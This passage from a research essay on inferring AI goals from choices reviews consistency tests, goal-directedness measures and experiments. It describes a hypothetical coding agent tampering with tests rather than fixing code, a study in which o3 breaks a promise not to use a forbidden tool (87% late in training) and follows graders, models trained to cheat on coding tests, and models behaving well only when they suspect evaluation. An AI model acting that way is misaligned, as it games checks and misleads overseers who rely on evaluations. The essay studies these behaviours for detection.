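| Best-fitting strict ranking | Fits five of six | Fix, tamper, ask, stop; or tamper, fix, ask, stop |

The coarse record leads to the most reassuring result because it omits the most important fact. Only choice 2 shows the agent tampering when it could have fixed the code. When the log no longer shows exactly which option the agent picked there, a single strict ranking fits the record, and it puts fixing first.

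With an attention filter, the agent must have noticed "ask" in choice 2 and ranked tampering above it, because removing "ask" gives the menu in choice 1 and changes the pick from tampering to fixing. The observer can't infer how the agent ranks fixing against tampering without a further assumption. If the agent considers at least two options on every menu, its picks from pairs show that it ranks fixing above tampering, so it must have overlooked the fix in choice 2.

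The record does not rule out random utility because it has only one pick per menu. Let p be the probability that the agent fixes the code in choice 1, so it tampers with probability 1 − p. Under random utility, adding "ask" cannot make tampering more likely, so the agent tampers in choice 2 with probability at most 1 − p. If the two runs are independent, both picks occur together with probability at most p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. An agent that follows each of the two rankings in the last row half the time would produce the whole record with probability exactly 1/4. If the observer planned to repeat choices 1 and 2 three times each and got the same picks every time, that result would have probability at most 1/64 under random utility, which would be good evidence against it.

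### What an exact test settles

Andrews argues that conditions such as GARP are a good basis for evaluating AI systems because they are necessary and sufficient for some objective to explain a model's choices. If the choices satisfy the condition, no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational by that standard. A researcher who checks only a few selected properties can't conclude this, since the model might violate another. The tests also need no correct answers or human ratings, only the model's replies to invented problems.

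Andrews applies the argument to probabilities, purchases and bets. For probabilities, the condition is that no set of bets the model would accept guarantees it a loss. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to get back $1. For purchases, the condition is GARP. For bets, Andrews uses Echenique and Saito's 2015 condition, which holds exactly when one set of probabilities and one increasing, concave utility function for money explain the choices.

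A record of choices can pass the test for purchases and fail the test for bets. Suppose claims that pay 1 if it rains cost 2 each, and claims that pay 1 if it stays dry cost 1 each. An agent buys four rain claims and one dry claim. Later, when both kinds cost 1, it buys one rain claim and two dry claims. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 5 on the second occasion, when the agent spent only 3.

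But under a concave utility function, where each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, no single set of probabilities fits both purchases. On the first occasion, rain claims cost twice as much as dry claims and the agent still bought more of them, so it must think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. On the second, both claims cost the same and the agent bought more dry claims, so it must think dry weather is at least as likely as rain.

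Passing therefore shows only that the data fit the standard the observer chose. Andrews acknowledges that this choice matters. Expected utility, for instance, rules out preferring known odds to unknown ones, although some people might want an AI system to have that preference. Andrews found no published results from applying the test for bets to language models.

The range of problems matters too. Chen and colleagues' budgets for GPT-3.5 had only two goods, so checking for longer cycles added nothing to the test. Andrews suggests that GARP may be more demanding with more goods.

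Andrews proposes using the size of a model's violations as a penalty in training, but grants that coherence does not make an objective good. In the coding example, the penalty would disappear whether training made the agent always fix the code or always tamper. Andrews therefore recommends combining the penalty with other training signals.

Andrews also counts contradictions between different wordings of the same problem. Counting these makes sense if users need the model to behave the same way however they phrase a request. It is less useful for inferring a goal, because a model with a stable goal could choose differently if a new wording changes what it believes about its situation.

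### Conditions for nearly rational agents

An exact test can fail an agent for one inconsistent choice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a more forgiving standard in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* to test whether the probabilities a model states could be the beliefs behind its decisions. Their later estimates of what models' medical errors cost used the same models, medical conditions and separate conversations for probabilities and decisions.

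In their definition, a near-rational agent chooses the probability qₐ of taking each action a so as to maximize

Σₐ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a strictly convex function, which can lead the agent to spread its choices over several actions. Depending on C, the agent may simply take better actions more often, or it may trade utility against staying close to a default way of behaving.

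Two conditions follow for decisions about whether a patient has a disease, whatever the agent's utility function:

- Once the observer knows the agent's belief about a patient, its action gives no further information about whether the patient has the disease.
- As the believed probability of disease rises, the agent shifts towards actions that are relatively better if the patient has it.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease but diagnoses it in half of them. If the disease turns out to be much more common in that half, the model's decisions used information that those probabilities left out.

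Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient if C only has to be convex, not strictly convex. If both hold, some agent of this kind could have held the stated beliefs and produced the same data. The utility function may depend on the action and the patient's true condition, but not on the details the model reads about the patient. If it could depend on those details, any decisions would fit, as in the triviality argument.

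The researchers used 200 cases for each disease and repeated each question five times. All 16 combinations of model and disease violated the first condition, but the violations were often small. Adding the model's action to its stated probability clearly improved predictions of the true condition in only eight combinations. The average improvement was about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for each of the others. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, clearly violated the second condition.

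This standard suits language models better than an exact test in one respect, because it allows for choices that vary between runs. But it needs the true outcomes, which an observer often lacks, and it tests a model's stated beliefs more directly than its goals. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the stated belief than to proving it, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

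### Judging a goal by its predictions

An observer can also judge a candidate goal by how well it predicts behaviour, using the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticized. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) allows for imperfect agents by using whatever degree of skill best predicts the observed actions. A mouse that chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, compared with the maximum of 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese.

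A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely it is that the behaviour has nothing to do with cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a minus sign could distinguish avoiding the cheese from seeking it. An observer would need that sign to tell whether an agent protects something or attacks it.

Even a perfect score covers only the situations in the data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat that someone rewires to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder. The goal of keeping the room warm predicted the thermostat's behaviour well until the rewiring. If an agent kept the room warm whatever its output controlled, that would be much better evidence that it had this goal.

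A change to the situation can also reveal an influence the fitted goal leaves out. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to move through a grid to a target square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the target. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, 97% of the model's moves were still the best ones for reaching the target, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The goal of reaching the target predicts nearly every move but doesn't explain why the model tended to move towards the key when it made mistakes.

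### Choosing menus that separate rival goals

If two goals predict the same choice from every menu in a record, more observations of those menus cannot distinguish the goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that tries to infer an agent's reward function. The learner cannot identify the function in a single fixed environment. If it can choose how actions lead to outcomes, it can recover the function as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of experiments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

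Menus illustrate why such a small number can be enough. Four options have 24 strict rankings. If an agent has no ties and makes no mistakes, the observer can offer all four options, then the three it did not pick, then the remaining two. Whatever the agent picks, the number of possible rankings falls from 24 to 6, then 2, then 1. The coding agent's record contains twice as many menus but does not settle whether it ranks fixing above tampering.

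When the observer can use only some menus, it is sensible to list the candidate goals, write down what each predicts on every possible menu, and offer the menu on which the predictions differ most. Amin and Singh prove that choosing the most informative available experiment at each step is nearly optimal. It also helps to include some menus on which all the goals predict the same pick. If the agent picks something else there, it may have misunderstood the task, or its goal may be missing from the list.

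Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from language models meet the assumptions behind such identification results, which require an agent to maximize its utility and generalize to new environments perfectly. With a less reliable agent, the observer has to offer each menu repeatedly and compare how often the agent chooses each option.

Offering an agent new options may not distinguish between rival goals that concern what other people want. An agent that wants to please its users and one that wants a high score from its grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. To tell them apart, the observer has to change the agent's beliefs about what users want or what the grader rewards.

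Changing an agent's beliefs or desires is easy in a simulation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) does this with a simulated agent, predicts its new goal, and compares the prediction with the goal the agent then pursues. With a language model, researchers can try to change a belief through further training.

### Teaching a model that graders and users disagree

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this approach to find out whose preferences models follow. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's outputs and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

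The researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained copies of the model on them. One copy's documents said that graders prefer one coding style and users prefer the other. A second copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then did the same coding tasks.

One of the choices was between two ways of building a list in Python, a comprehension (a single expression) or a loop. The table shows what three simple goals predict:

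| Goal | Graders want comprehensions, users want loops | Graders want loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | Comprehension | Loop |
| Please users | Loop | Comprehension |
| Write comprehensions | Comprehension | Comprehension |

The first measure is the rate of comprehensions in the first column minus the rate in the second. It is positive for a model that follows graders, negative for one that follows users, and zero for one that responds only to style. For their main results, Højmark and colleagues instead compared the log-odds of the two rates, because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to change.

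Teaching both preferences at once was essential. In early trials, documents described only one authority's preference, and models tended to infer that others shared it. A model that learned graders wanted comprehensions might then have written them to please users.

The main experiment covered three style choices and every pair of four authorities: graders, users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Testing both directions of disagreement required 36 trained copies for each of four stages of o3's training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence relative to each other authority grew from the earliest stage to the latest, while the differences in influence among the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

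The largest effect concerned honesty. The model could finish one task only by using a file-editing tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. The documents said either that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when graders reward finishing | Broke its promise when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
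| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that always kept its promises would score 0% in both columns, and one that followed the leadership would score higher in the second. The late version's choices fit neither pattern. Its 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that graders reward finishing barely changed its rate, while learning that they reward honesty changed it a great deal.

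Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the authority each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favoured graders. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points.

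The method assumes that training on the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after. Models also did not always recall the documents while working, so a small gap might mean only that training failed to change their beliefs. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks. The model might also follow some authority that the researchers did not include.

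Even a large gap does not fully identify the goal. A model might value a high score for its own sake, or it might seek one to avoid modification and pursue another goal later. In either case, it would follow the grader in this experiment. Telling the two cases apart would require situations in which a high score no longer helped with the other goal.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being evaluated may see a different menu from the one the observer records. What the observer records as "tamper with the test" may be, to the model, "tamper while researchers are watching", which may have very different consequences. If the model suspects only some tests, it can appear to contradict itself even though its goal is consistent. If it suspects every test, its choices may be consistent but still tell the observer little about what it would do outside tests.

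Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognizing such tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only the choice would have counted it as evidence that the model follows users. This is partly why the researchers taught preferences through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether such statements affect behaviour. In one experiment, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning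 models. Models may also act on a suspicion that they are being tested without mentioning it.

Suspicion could explain all six of the coding agent's choices. Suppose the agent ranks tampering first, then fixing, asking and stopping, but it fixes the code if it suspects a test, and suspects one whenever there is nobody to ask. It would then fix the code in choice 1 and tamper in choice 2, and its other four picks would also match the record. Two new menus separate this explanation from the two best-fitting rankings:

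| Explanation | Fix, tamper, stop | Fix, tamper, ask, stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks fixing first; choice 2 was a slip | Fix | Fix |
| Ranks tampering first; choice 1 was a slip | Tamper | Tamper |
| Ranks tampering first; fixes when it suspects a test | Fix | Tamper |

The observer should repeat both menus, because another slip could produce any of these patterns. They also have to say in advance what makes the agent suspicious, just as they need independent grounds for a social norm.

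Researchers can also try to change the suspicion directly. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The model added them less often when researchers changed its internal activations to make it act as if it were in ordinary use. If the same kind of change made the coding agent start tampering, its earlier fixes would be poor evidence that it ranks fixing first.

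### Matching the standard to the question

To detect incoherence, an observer should use an exact test with enough power that a careless agent would fail it. For separate options, the test needs overlapping menus, some repeated choices, and each option shown in different positions. A test that rules out ties is a useful first screen, but if the agent fails, the observer should run a small-improvement test before calling it incoherent. When there are many repetitions, a random utility model is more suitable because it doesn't treat every variation in choice as a contradiction.

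For purchases, the observer can report a score such as the CCEI as well as whether the record passes. Hu and colleagues offer another score, based on coarse data. They replace each recorded purchase with a set of nearby bundles and enlarge the sets until the record passes. The larger the sets have to be, the less consistent the purchases were.

The coarse-data and limited-consideration standards are better suited to checking whether an incomplete log or an overlooked option could explain a failure. They should not be an observer's first choice for showing that an agent is coherent, because both can hide a real contradiction. In the coding example, the coarse-data standard hid the tampering, and the limited-consideration standard allowed for a missed fix. An observer who relies on either needs evidence that the log was unclear or that the agent missed the option.

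Attributing a goal to an agent requires finding the objective that best fits its choices and testing that objective on new cases, preferably ones in which the observer has changed the agent's situation or beliefs. Passing a strict consistency test is neither necessary nor sufficient for attributing a goal. The late version of o3 did not choose the same way every time, but its response to opposite beliefs about graders is better evidence of what it was pursuing than a perfect consistency score on unrelated menus would be.

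An observer can rule out a goal by using weak rationalization with a class that contains only that goal. This doesn't require knowing every acceptable option or finding the true goal. If the goal ranks fixing the code strictly above tampering, a single choice to tamper shows that the agent doesn't always act on that goal, provided that the agent could have fixed the code, knew it could, and understood what it was doing. If the agent can slip, the observer needs enough repetitions to show that tampering is more than an occasional mistake.

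It is much harder to rule out a harmful goal than a good one. One clear case of deliberate tampering counts against the claim that an agent always prefers to fix the code. But an agent that would tamper if it thought nobody was checking would also fix the code a thousand times in a row, unless some of the menus convinced it that it was unobserved.
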